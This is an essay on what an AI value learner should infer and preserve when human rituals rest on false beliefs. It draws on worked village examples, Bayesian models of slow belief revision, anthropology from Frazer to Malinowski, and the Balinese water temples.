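# What a value learner should preserve when human practices rest on false beliefs

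## The question, and one ritual worked through in numbers

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from their behaviour, words or choices, then acts on what it infers. Researchers took up the idea because it has proved very hard to write down human goals by hand in a form that a machine could safely pursue. The best-known methods, called inverse reinforcement learning, start from a person's actions and search for the goals that would make those actions sensible.

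A list of what people prefer is not enough for this purpose, because it leaves out why they prefer it. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives an example from American law, which once held that landowners controlled all the airspace above their land. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Landowners lost little, but a system that had recorded only their preference for unlimited ownership could not have inferred that.

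People's reasons for a practice matter most when those reasons are false. A practice is a socially shared, repeated way of acting, such as a ritual, a taboo or a rite of passage. Its justifying belief is the factual claim people give as their reason for it, for example that a ceremony brings rain. Factual correction replaces a false justifying belief with a true one. This can happen in the person, who learns that ceremonies do not affect the weather, or only in the AI's model of the person, when the AI works out what the person would choose if they knew.

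Correction of this kind is the simplest form of extrapolation, which means working out what people would want under better conditions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In his minimal example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision (box A) from his volition (box B), and thinks that just handing him box A would not help him. The helper could tell Fred, give him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Few people would find this case troubling, since Fred has no feelings about the boxes, but people often do have feelings about ceremonies.

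### One act, several values

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. His act fits both explanations, and only further information about his tastes or beliefs can favour one.

Programs that weigh both readings have existed for a decade. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a character's preferences and beliefs from its walk through a small grid of streets. In one example, the character takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café, and a noodle shop in the same streets is shut. If the character thought the noodle shop was open, the detour suggests a strong liking for noodles. Otherwise, the route is no evidence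 about noodles either way. The program assigned probabilities to combinations of preference and belief. Evans and colleagues found that a few actions often fit several sets of preferences, and volunteers asked to explain the same walks also gave a range of explanations.

The ambiguity about a ceremony can stay harmless for a long time. As long as everyone believes the ceremony brings rain, a system that helps stage it serves the people who want rain as well as it serves the people who love the ceremony. Once people stop believing, the two groups want different things.

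### Value that runs through belief

De Font-Reaulx offers a formula that shows where the belief enters. He treats values as psychological facts: each outcome a person cares about has a number attached, its value V. Part of that number may be intrinsic value, the worth an outcome has for its own sake. The rest is instrumental value, the worth it has because the person expects it to bring about something else. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she does not want the flu. Being vaccinated need have no intrinsic value for her at all. For an outcome o that bears on other outcomes x₁ to xₙ, the formula is:

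V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, and Impact is the difference that o makes to each of the others:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)·P(x | o) + V(not x)·P(not x | o)] − [V(x)·P(x | not o) + V(not x)·P(not x | not o)]

The first bracket is the expected value with respect to x if o happens, and the second is the same quantity if o does not happen. The difference between them measures only what o changes. If Miriam were already immune, vaccination would have no instrumental value for her, however much she dreaded the flu.

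P is the agent's own probability. It need not match the true one, and the whole difficulty about false beliefs sits in that gap.

De Font-Reaulx adds that the probabilities should describe what would follow if someone made o happen, not merely what tends to accompany it. Villagers who hold their ceremony when the clouds gather will see rain after most ceremonies, even if they know that the clouds cause it. Villagers who know this don't have the causal belief at issue here, that holding the ceremony makes rain more likely than it would otherwise have been.

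### Four villages

Suppose that a rain ceremony uses food and labour worth 3 units to a village, that rain is worth 20, and that no rain is worth 0. The numbers are invented and the unit is arbitrary. The villagers think the chance of rain is 0.5 without the ceremony and 0.8 with it, so the ceremony's instrumental value to them is 20 × 0.8 − 20 × 0.5, or 6. The chance is actually 0.5 either way, so correcting their belief reduces this value to 0. Four villages share all of this and differ in one respect each.

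The people of village A want only rain. The ceremony is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to them before their belief is corrected and −3 afterward, so they stop. David Hume described this case in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that when he wills an action only as a means to some good, and then discovers that it does not cause that good, the action "must become indifferent" to him. Village A ends up below indifference because the ceremony is also a burden.

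In village B, people want rain and also value the rite itself, at 5. They put the rite's net value at 8 before their false belief is corrected and 2 after, so they continue it. Had they valued the rite itself at only 2, its net value after correction would have been −1, and they would have stopped even though they still valued it for its own sake. Abandoning a practice is therefore weak evidence that nobody valued it for its own sake.

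Village C gains 5 in trust because neighbours see one another taking part. The ceremony works there as a costly signal, an act that shows commitment because an uncommitted person would not think it worth doing. Its net value is 8 before the villagers' views on weather are corrected. Afterwards it is 2 if neighbours still read participation as a sign of commitment, and −3 if they do not. The net value stays at zero or higher as long as at least three-fifths of the trust survives. How much survives depends on what the villagers believe about one another, and correcting their views on weather does not settle that.

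In village D, the ceremony sets a common planting date. This coordination is worth 5, but nobody there has noticed the benefit. Anthropologists and sociologists call this a latent function, a useful effect of a practice that its participants neither intend nor notice. The formula uses the villagers' own probabilities, so it omits this benefit. They value the ceremony at 3 before correction and −3 after, as in village A, and they stop holding it. Its true net value is 5 − 3 = 2, so they lose 2 by stopping, even though the belief they acted on is true. The correction fixed one mistake but left them unaware of the coordination benefit. If they had learned both facts, they would have valued the ceremony at 2 and continued.

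| Village | What the ceremony brings, apart from any rain | Net value before correction, as villagers see it | Net value after correction, as villagers see it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 3 | −3 | They stop |
| B | The rite itself, worth 5 | 8 | 2 | They continue |
| C | Trust, worth 5 | 8 | 2 or −3 | It depends on how others read the act |
| D | Common planting dates, worth 5, unnoticed | 3 | −3 | They stop and lose a net benefit of 2 |

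Before correction all four villages hold the ceremony, so an observer can infer only that its net value to them is above zero. The observer would learn more by making the ceremony more burdensome. Villages A and D would give it up once the added burden exceeded 3, and villages B and C once it exceeded 8. This test would not distinguish A from D, or B from C. Even full knowledge of what the people of A and D want and believe would not distinguish those two, because they differ only in a fact about farming.

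### Mistaking one village for another

A value learner can misread what people value if it assumes that they know what it knows. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly. The person prefers to see the robot go left because they believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. In fact, the left side is a dead end. If the learner knows this and assumes that the person does too, it will conclude that the person finds something very rewarding at the left edge. The learner can make the same mistake in village A. It sees people give up 3 for a ceremony that cannot bring rain, assumes that they know it cannot, and infers that they value the rite itself at 3 or more. It has mistaken village A for village B, and it will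 keep staging ceremonies even though the people only wanted water.

A value learner can avoid this error in principle. Marklund and Van Roy propose a model in which a person's choice between two stretches of events reflects the rewards within each stretch plus the person's estimate of what will come afterwards. They prove that if people's choices meet two consistency conditions, a learner using this model recovers their goals even when those estimates are mistaken. However, formal results on inferring values show limits to how far real choices allow this.

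How much harm the confusion can do depends on the environment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built an example with three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. After each visit to the goal, the agent spends a long time back in the waiting state. Suppose the learner wrongly credits the stepping stone with a twentieth of the goal's reward because people keep heading there. If the goal's reward is large enough and the wait long enough, the best plan according to the learned rewards is to stay on the stepping stone forever. The agent then loses 1 at every step, which is the worst result possible in the example. Marklund and colleagues prove this only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem to later work. They also cite an earlier experiment with the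 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent that had learned its rewards from people climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

A system with the same fault might hold rain ceremonies every week and never dig a well. The opposite fault, which is just as easy to build in, is to assume that every practice is for its stated purpose. A learner with this fault will treat village B like village A and drop a ceremony still worth 2 to the people who held it.

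### What asking can settle

One remedy is to ask people whether they would keep the ceremony if it did not bring rain. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a paper against aligning AI with people's aggregate preferences, treats such questions as a real improvement on ordinary feedback, but a partial one, because a person's existing beliefs can distort the answer. In the example, people in village A can truthfully say no, and people in village B can truthfully say yes. People in village C would have to predict their neighbours. People in village D would sincerely say no, but a system that acted on that answer would leave them worse off by 2.

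Asking or telling may also change what people value. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) models a person's beliefs and preferences as separate hidden quantities that can both change in response to what an AI system does and how it presents information. The village arithmetic changes P but holds r fixed, which assumes that learning the truth about rain would not make anyone value the ceremony more or less. This assumption is convenient but probably false for some practices.

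De Font-Reaulx ends his paper with a question his formula does not answer. If someone values smoking only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health, should an AI system help them smoke, or act on what they would want if they knew better? Many people will lean towards the second answer for the smoker. For ceremonies, there are at least four positions. Each takes one of the villages as its model, though a real ceremony may well resemble several of them at once.

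If most practices are like the one in village A, people value the promised result, so a value learner should correct the belief and pursue the rain, or at least the water, by means that work. If most are like village B's, people value the practice itself, and it can keep its worth after the belief that justified it has gone. If most are like village C's, people value the commitment the practice displays, and the learner should protect their ability to show it and to recognise it in others. If most are like village D's, the learner should preserve the practice's useful effects, including those its participants have never noticed.

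## The view that people value the goal, so the belief should be corrected

People who hold a rain ceremony often say that they do it to get rain, and the simplest view is that this is why they do it. The ceremony is then a tool, and they would exchange it for a better one if they knew it did not work. On this view, most practices that rest on false beliefs resemble the one in village A.

Anthropologists call this approach intellectualism, because it traces magic to people's reasoning about causes. It goes back to Edward Tylor and James Frazer in the nineteenth century. Hong and Henrich (2021) write in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* that both men treated magic as false science, a failed attempt to achieve its stated goals.

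Frazer thought much of this reasoning followed two principles, which *The Agential View of Misfortune* (Planer and Sterelny, 2024) summarises. Under the principle of similarity, things that look alike can affect each other, so a sorcerer attacks a figurine to hurt the person it resembles. Under the principle of contagion, things that were once in contact stay connected, so a sorcerer can work on a victim through something the victim has touched. Both principles are general claims about how the world works, and both are false. Robin Horton, who compared African traditional thought with Western science in 1967, also stressed the practical, causal reasoning behind ritual.

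Many other anthropologists rejected intellectualism. They thought it ignored the social setting of magic, and they often wanted to defend the people they studied against the charge of irrationality. They argued that a rite expresses values or holds a community together, even if its participants say it brings rain.

Intellectualists also have to explain why some rites last for centuries when people usually throw away tools that do not work. The sociologist Ze Hong (2025), in *When Rituals Fail*, argues that people do learn from failed rites, but so slowly and privately that the rites survive.

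### Eight excuses for an oracle

The best-known examples come from the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described in 1937. As Planer and Sterelny explain, when the Azande consulted their most trusted oracle, a specialist gave a chicken a measured dose of poison while someone asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether witchcraft threatened a planned marriage. The answer depended on whether the chicken lived or died.

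The oracle was sometimes wrong, and Hong quotes Evans-Pritchard's list of the reasons Azande gave. They said that someone had gathered the wrong kind of poison, kept it too long or used it improperly, or that someone had broken a taboo. They also blamed interference by witchcraft or sorcery, and the anger of ghosts or of the owners of the forest where the poison creeper grew.

Philosophers of science call assumptions like these auxiliary hypotheses. They are extra conditions that must hold for a theory to yield a prediction, so when the prediction fails, they may be at fault instead of the theory. A chemist whose experiment goes wrong will suspect a dirty flask long before she doubts the periodic table. Tylor attributed such excuses to the magician's impudence. In one of his examples, a magician promises a son, and when a daughter is born, he claims that a hostile rival changed the child.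 Hong, following the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman, thinks excuses can be entirely rational if people already have strong reasons to trust the rite.

### How much one failure should change a belief

Suppose a villager thinks a rain rite works as long as everyone observes its conditions. Let h be "this kind of rite works", a be "the rite met every condition" and d be "no rain comes". P(a|h) is the villager's probability that the rite met every condition, assuming that this kind of rite works.

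If h and a are both true, rain is certain. In every other case nobody is making rain, and it stays dry with some probability q. The chance of failure is therefore q(1 − P(a|h)) if the rite works, and q if it does not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(h|d) = P(h)·q(1 − P(a|h)) / [P(h)·q(1 − P(a|h)) + (1 − P(h))·q]

The q cancels, and the rest simplifies to the formula that Hong takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

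P(h|d) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h))

Suppose two villagers are both 95% confident in the rite, and it then fails once. The first was 90% sure that the rite had met every condition, so her confidence should fall to about 66%. The second thought there was only a 10% chance that it had, so hers should fall to about 94%.

Repeated failures are easier to follow in odds. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and each failure multiplies the odds by 1 − P(a|h). After two failures in a row, the first villager's confidence falls to 0.16. The second villager's confidence falls below one half only after 28 failures in a row.

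A long list of conditions easily produces the second villager's attitude. If a rite has eight independent conditions and each holds three times in four, all eight hold only one time in ten.

Rain also follows some ceremonies by chance. If it follows half of them whatever anyone does, each success multiplies the second villager's odds by 1.1, which almost cancels the effect of a failure. After fifty yearly ceremonies, half of them successful, her confidence would still be about 0.94. It would take nearly 600 ceremonies to bring it down to 0.5.

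The view that people want only the rain faces a difficulty, because the conditions that protect the belief also make the ceremony less worth holding. In the four villages, rain was worth 20, the ceremony's burden was 3, and the chance of rain without it was 0.5. The first villager should value the ceremony at about 8.6 before subtracting its burden, so she should take part, but a couple of dry years should lead her to give up the belief. The second villager should think that the ceremony adds less than 0.05 to the chance of rain. That is worth about 1 to her, which is less than the burden, so she should not take part.

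This difficulty does not arise for some rites. Hong notes that many require few resources, and that people may expect disapproval or supernatural punishment if they skip them. Desperation would also remove the difficulty, since even the second villager should join in if rain were worth 70 during a drought. People may also feel confident beforehand and think of the conditions only afterwards, although that is inconsistent with Bayes' theorem. But Hong also says that some rites require substantial resources, and slow learning about rain is probably only part of the reason people hold such a ceremony every year.

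### Whether failure weakens belief at all

In this model, confidence always falls a little after a failure. Horton, by contrast, thought that a client whose diviners fail him repeatedly never takes this as evidence against the spirits they name. Hong replies that a visiting anthropologist could easily miss a small private change. This is plausible, but it makes the model's claim hard to refute. Hong suggests testing the claim with simulated rituals and by looking for indirect signs of doubt, such as hesitation or reduced effort.

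Hong, Zhang and Wang (2025) attempted a test using prayer in *Evidential Vulnerability of Religious Beliefs in the Context of Petitionary Prayers*. They ran one survey in China and two international surveys online. They described people who prayed to pass an exam, for a sick mother's recovery or for a father's safe flight, and asked believers to rate how the outcome would change the person's faith, from −3 (definitely decrease) to +3 (definitely increase).

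Chinese Christians predicted that faith would fall by an average of 0.39 after the failed exam and 0.67 after a fatal plane crash. They expected answered prayers to strengthen faith more than unanswered prayers would weaken it. In the online survey, Hindus also predicted that a fellow believer's faith would fall after a failure. These results roughly fit the model, but others do not. Muslims predicted that faith would grow slightly even after an unanswered prayer, and several described such failures as tests from God. Christians in the online survey answered similarly when asked about their own faith.

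Someone who follows Bayes' theorem can't expect to become more confident whatever happens, because they should then already be more confident now. The participants also thought that a safe flight would strengthen faith considerably, although nearly all flights are safe. Hong and colleagues stress that they collected predictions and did not measure actual changes in belief. Some people may have been describing how a good believer ought to respond. The surveys are therefore only weak evidence for slow erosion.

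A study from the 1950s seemed to show that a failed prediction can strengthen belief. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Leon Festinger and two fellow psychologists reported that the group kept its beliefs and began seeking converts after nothing happened. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions.

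Newly opened archives contradict this story. Kelly (2025) found in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that the group had actively sought converts before the date and quickly abandoned the prophecy afterwards. Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers had also interfered. One posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the study. Researchers who later studied other groups with failed prophecies generally did not find the reported surge in recruitment.

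In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) also disputes the wider claim that religious groups usually survive such disappointments. One reason to doubt it is that scholars can find surviving groups more easily than extinct ones. The corrected history of Martin's group fits the intellectualist view quite well. When a flood is predicted for a specific date, its failure to arrive is hard to explain away, so a single failure can badly damage the belief.

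### Why doubts stay private

Even a very slow loss of confidence would eventually end a rite if each generation began with only the confidence its parents had left. Hong argues that losses rarely build up this way in traditional societies, because people seldom pass their doubts on to others.

Part of the reason is that people without written records tend to retell successes and to forget or reinterpret failures. If rain follows half of a village's ceremonies, and people retell every success but only one failure in four, their children will hear that the ceremony works 80% of the time, even if nobody lies. This is also what the people of the four villages believe.

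People also learn by watching their neighbours. They see everyone attend the ceremony and conclude that everyone believes in it, though many may have come out of habit or caution. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when each person doubts privately and mistakes the others' conformity for confidence. Hong cites a study of a healing rite among the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where participants showed confidence in public but privately wondered whether the rite was working.

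Speaking up can be risky too. Some communities put pressure on dissenters, and some religions condemn disbelief. Planer and Sterelny suggest that where people fear sorcery, a sceptic may look like a sorcerer who wants everyone else to drop their guard. In other traditions, the gods are said to hide from anyone who tries to test them, so a failed test doesn't count as evidence against them.

Modern science counters all this with institutions such as written records, open criticism and controlled trials, which let people combine evidence that no one could gather alone. Hong thinks rites survive more because people lack such institutions than because of any fault in their reasoning.

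A value learner that watches public behaviour can make the same mistake as the neighbours and infer from a full turnout at the ceremony that the villagers are sure it works. Some of them may be much closer to accepting a factual correction than they look.

### What people do when a rite fails

If rites were only symbolic, it would not matter much whether the rain came. Hong cites ethnographic reports of communities that beat or executed rainmakers who failed. Failures also led people to try to tell competent specialists from frauds.

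Specialists seem to know that their clients watch whether they succeed. Planer and Sterelny report that Aboriginal doctors in western Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, sometimes turned down hopeless cases by saying that the patient had called them too late. They also think the most impressive rainmakers probably worked in seasons when rain was already likely. *Instrumentality, empiricism, and rationality in Nuosu divination* (Hong and Henrich, 2025) examines how diviners among the Nuosu of south-west China assess results and refine their methods over time.

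This is good evidence that participants want the promised result, but much weaker evidence that they want nothing else. The people of village B, who also love their ceremony for its own sake, would be just as angry with a rainmaker in a dry year.

*Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a burdensome practice that does not achieve its purpose can persist without giving people any other benefit. Those who reject intellectualism argue that people must be getting something else from such a practice, such as confidence or social cohesion. In the experiment, 480 people played an online game in which each player fed nine virtual plants. A player could use up to sixteen nutrients per round, which cost 2 points each if blue, 6 if yellow and 10 if red. Apart from luck, only the number of plants fed affected the harvest, so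 the best plan was to give each plant one blue nutrient. The players had to discover this for themselves.

Each person played six rounds and then wrote advice for the next group of three. The newcomers saw the advice and final scores of three predecessors and chose one to learn from. Each chain ran for four generations.

Half of the players saw only grey plants, and the solutions they passed on improved by about 17 points per generation. The other half saw coloured plants. The colours had no effect on the harvest, but the most common solution was to match them, giving red nutrients to red plants and a mixture of red and blue to purple ones. Matching cost about five times as much as the best plan, and scores in this half did not improve significantly over the generations.

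When the players with coloured plants chose whom to learn from, they picked the highest scorer 78% of the time, so they were not ignoring results. However, they tried fewer alternatives. About 52% of their solutions were unique, compared with 78% among the players with grey plants. The loss from matching colours was also hard to notice, because it was roughly 70 points, while chance could change the harvest of a fully fed field by as much as 360.

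These players earned a bonus for high scores and had no community to hold together or gods to honour. A useless and expensive method still survived among them, so a practice's survival elsewhere does not prove that it has a hidden benefit. Saral and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It cannot show how many real practices persist for this reason. A few players may also simply have enjoyed matching the colours.

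### What the definition leaves out

Hong defines ritual as ineffective technology, meaning practices that people use to achieve specific outcomes but that, according to modern science, cannot produce them. He deliberately leaves out secular ceremonies such as weddings and sporting events. Critics can fairly object that this selects the cases that suit him, since anyone who looks only at failed attempts to get results will find that people perform rituals to get results.

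Hong says that he chose the definition to emphasize the instrumental side of ritual and that he does not offer it as a universal account. His evidence therefore supports only the claim that when a practice is supposed to produce a specific result, people usually care whether they get it. It does not show what share of all practices are of this kind, or that people who want the result have no other reason for taking part.

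A value learner can't apply this view to every practice. A wedding or a coming-of-age rite may have no promised result that anyone could check. In that case, correcting factual beliefs removes nothing and gives the learner no goal to pursue by other means.

### Fred's diamond and the rule for a value learner

On this view, the rule is to correct the belief and keep the goal. In the formula for value, the learner replaces people's false probabilities with true ones but doesn't change what they value for its own sake. It then looks for a better way to get the result. In village A, it would stop helping with the ceremony and dig a well.

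The villagers asked for rain, but they probably wanted it for their crops, so a learner that digs a well has treated rain as a means too. This takes the rule one step beyond what the villagers said, and each such step adds another guess about what people ultimately want.

The rule is a small part of Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the part about what people would want if they "knew more". Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing Fred box A, which does not hold the diamond, would not help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the box with the diamond, whichever one that was, and would have asked for box B if he had known the truth.

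All these reasons support the same conclusion about Fred, but they can support different conclusions about a ceremony. The people of village B are disappointed when no rain comes, yet they would hold their ceremony again even if they knew it had no effect on the weather.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to their present self. The distance is short if the person would readily agree after hearing the explanation. It is medium if they would need a long education and much argument before the conclusion became obvious. It is long if they could not understand the wish at all.

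Fred's distance is short, because he can open the boxes and look. A rain ceremony is harder, because the villager whose confidence hardly changed in fifty years will not give up her belief after one conversation. An AI system could supply the records that her village lacks, since fifty villages that each hold one ceremony a year would produce 600 results in twelve years. But she would have to trust the records and accept other villages' ceremonies as tests of her own. The distance is probably medium, and Yudkowsky wants an AI to be more cautious about acting as distance grows.

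Yudkowsky uses the word "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves. He would call Fred's volition muddled if Fred refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky would give muddled wishes less weight when they conflict with other people's clear ones.

Fred's indignation at finding the box empty shows that he wanted the diamond all along. If he had been content with the empty box, it would be doubtful whether he had ever cared about the diamond. Similarly, a village that rejects any criticism of its ceremony but beats its rainmaker in a dry year shows that it wanted rain.

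Correcting a belief need not remove every wish connected with it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes this hope would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred learned that such beings are a myth. Fred wanted to be free of hatred, and he can still want that.

Philosophers had developed similar ideas earlier, in informed-desire theories. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would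 want him to want clear fluids instead. Critics question whether an informed self has such authority over the actual one.

### When people already know the physical facts

Planer and Sterelny show that belief in sorcery often persists after people learn the true causes of events, which suggests that ignorance is not the only source of false beliefs about causes. In many small societies, people blame deaths and accidents on other people's magic even when they understand the physical cause. They may know that a man died from a snake's venom, but they also ask why the snake was there just as he walked by, and they conclude that somebody used magic to bring it there.

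It is also unlikely that people came to believe in sorcery by seeing it appear to work. Anyone who attempts it does so in secret, so others have little chance to notice a death following a spell. Healers and rainmakers work in public, so people can see the successes that are bound to happen by luck. Intellectualism therefore explains rain ceremonies better than it explains sorcery. Planer and Sterelny think children may accept the belief because most adults around them already do, but consider its origin unsolved.

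This objection seriously weakens the idea that a lesson in physics will correct a false belief, but it weakens the claim about what people value much less. People who fear sorcery want to stay alive and protect their families, and the belief serves those goals very badly. Planer and Sterelny cite the anthropologist Bruce Knauft's work among the Gebusi of Papua New Guinea, mostly from the 1970s and early 1980s. He estimated that about a third of adult deaths there were violent, and that somewhat more than half of those resulted from accusations of sorcery. The accusers believed they were punishing murderers, and they would have had no such reason to kill if they had known that nobody had committed a murder.

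A value learner would still have to identify which belief causes the harm, and better technology may not change that belief. In the 1970s the Yolngu of northern Australia used Western medicine but feared sorcerers as much as ever. Sterelny met a guide on the Sepik River in Papua New Guinea who was proud of having secured clean water for his village. The guide became visibly distressed when he realized he had lost an old T-shirt, because he believed a sorcerer could use it to harm him.

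## The view that the practice's useful effects should be preserved

A practice can fail at its intended purpose and still do something else that people need. The ceremony in village D brought no rain, but it set a common planting date, and the village was worse off after giving it up. Functionalists, who dominated British anthropology from the 1920s to the 1950s, thought many customs worked like this. If they were right, a value learner that corrects a false belief and then lets the practice lapse may also end the practice's useful effects.

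### Calm, cohesion and effects that nobody intends

Bronislaw Malinowski spent about two years on the Trobriand Islands, off eastern New Guinea, during the First World War. His *Magic, Science and Religion and Other Essays* (1948) describes gardeners there who knew their soils, seeds and seasons well and also performed magic over every garden. They used work to fix problems such as a broken fence, and magic against what work could not control, such as droughts, blight and locusts.

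Malinowski considered fishing a crucial test. Villagers on the inner lagoon fished by poisoning the water, which was safe and always yielded plenty, and they had no magic for it. Fishing on the open sea was dangerous and catches varied greatly, and there was extensive magic for it. Malinowski concluded that people use magic where their knowledge is insufficient. He wrote that its function is "to ritualize man's optimism", which lets people carry out risky tasks with confidence.

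Malinowski agreed with Frazer that magic is a pseudo-science with practical aims, but he thought it did people good anyway. He reported that Trobriand fishermen used magic on the open sea but not in the lagoon, where their methods were reliable. This does not prove that magic calmed them, because an intellectualist, who sees magic as a mistaken attempt to control events, would expect the same pattern. People with a reliable method have no reason to look for another, and they can't credit a spell for a catch they always get.

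A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, a leading British functionalist, doubted that rites relieve anxiety. In his 1939 lecture *Taboo*, he argued that one could just as easily say rites create anxiety, since people who had never heard of a rite would not worry about omitting it. He used "function" in a strictly biological sense, as the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society notes. A custom's function is what it does to keep a social structure going, just as a heart's function is what it does to keep the body alive. In the Andaman Islands, where he had done fieldwork, expectant parents avoided certain foods and their neighbours stopped using their names. He thought such rules made the whole community treat a birth as its concern.

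Later writers use a distinction that the American sociologist Robert Merton drew in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949) between manifest functions, which participants intend and recognise, and latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise, like the planting date in village D. One of his examples was the rain ceremonies of the Hopi of Arizona, which may strengthen the group by regularly bringing its scattered members together. An observer who checks only the weather will miss this effect and dismiss the ceremonies as superstition. Merton also warned against assuming that every custom is useful. Some do harm, some help one group at another's expense, and a different arrangement can often do the same job.

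### Testing whether ritual calms people

Experimenters can test Malinowski's claim directly by making people anxious and then varying what they do next. Lang and colleagues (2020), in *The role of ritual behaviour in anxiety reduction*, did this with 75 members of the Marathi Hindu community in Mauritius. According to UConn Today's *Life-hack*, the researchers asked each participant to plan for a natural disaster and said that government experts would evaluate the plan. Half then performed a familiar ritual at a local temple, while the others sat and relaxed in a non-religious space. The ritual group reported less anxiety afterwards, and their heart rates indicated less stress.

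The two groups differed in several ways. The temple, the movements, the familiar words and the belief in divine help could each have caused the difference in outcomes.

Lang, Krátký and Xygalatas (2022), in *Effects of predictable behavioral patterns on anxiety dynamics*, tried to isolate the effect of repetition. They thought that a rigid sequence might soothe people because every step is predictable. They asked 268 students in the Czech Republic to prepare a speech that experts would analyse. Then, for three minutes, some students followed a dot that moved in a fixed pattern, or recited one Esperanto stanza repeatedly. Others followed a dot that moved unpredictably, or read the same words in random order. The rest watched a blank grid.

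The prospect of the speech raised average anxiety from about 12 to 24 on a scale from 0 to 100. Anxiety then fell by 5.5 points among the students who had done something repetitive, but it fell almost as much among the others, and the differences were too uncertain to generalize beyond these students. Many students had not felt anxious to begin with. Among those whom the task had affected more, the groups differed more clearly in bodily signs of anxiety.

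A field study, *Dance for the dead*, found that people who took part in a festival were, if anything, slightly more anxious than others, although anxiety was very low in the whole population. Believing in ancestral spirits and watching the festival were each associated with lower anxiety.

Malinowski's claim therefore has some support for familiar rites performed under real stress, but very little for ritual movements alone. If the calm comes from believing that a rite protects the boat, a value learner can't expect the calm to remain after correcting that belief. Confidence can also be dangerous. Hong mentions charms worn for invulnerability to bullets, and a soldier who trusts one would be safer if he were afraid.

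### Water temples and rice pests

Functionalists have better evidence from farming and food, where researchers can count harvests and illnesses. Balinese farmers have grown rice on irrigated terraces for centuries. Farmers who share a water source form an association called a subak. Representatives of the subaks meet at water temples to agree on a planting schedule. The temples honour farming deities and the Goddess of the Lake.

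Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, explain why the schedule matters. If neighbouring fields lie fallow at the same time, rats and insects lose their habitat and their numbers fall sharply. But if every field needs flooding at the same time, there may not be enough water.

Lansing and Miller reduce the problem to two farmers, one upstream of the other, who each choose between two planting dates. An undamaged harvest is worth 1. If both choose the same date, the downstream farmer loses a share δ of his crop because the upstream farmer takes water first. If they choose different dates, pests move between the fields and each farmer loses a share ρ.

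| | Same date | Different dates |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream harvest | 1 | 1 − ρ |
| Downstream harvest | 1 − δ | 1 − ρ |
| Total | 2 − δ | 2 − 2ρ |

The upstream farmer always prefers to plant on the same date as the downstream farmer. The downstream farmer has reason to agree only if his loss from pests, ρ, would be at least as large as his loss from the water shortage, δ. If δ is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5, the farmers harvest 1.7 between them when they plant together, but only 1.35 on average when each picks a date at random. Both want a common date and neither cares which date it is, so they only need someone to announce one. A temple can do this without any power to punish, because each farmer does best by following the schedule.

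Lansing and Miller report that pests destroy around 1% of the crop when farmers synchronise their harvests, and more than 50% when they crop continually.

In the 1970s, on the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, the government required farmers to plant new high-yielding rice two or three times a year. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali, and the temples no longer controlled irrigation. Local agricultural offices soon reported chaotic water schedules and severe pest outbreaks. A new variety resisted the brown planthopper but was damaged by a virus, and its replacement was damaged by a fungus. Harvests fell sharply between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost almost their entire crop.

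According to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, the anthropologist Stephen Lansing tried to persuade officials that the temple rituals had managed the ecology successfully, but the officials kept to their plan. Official reports had mentioned the temples only as a "rice cult". By the mid-1980s, under strong pressure from farmers, officials began to recognise what the temples did.

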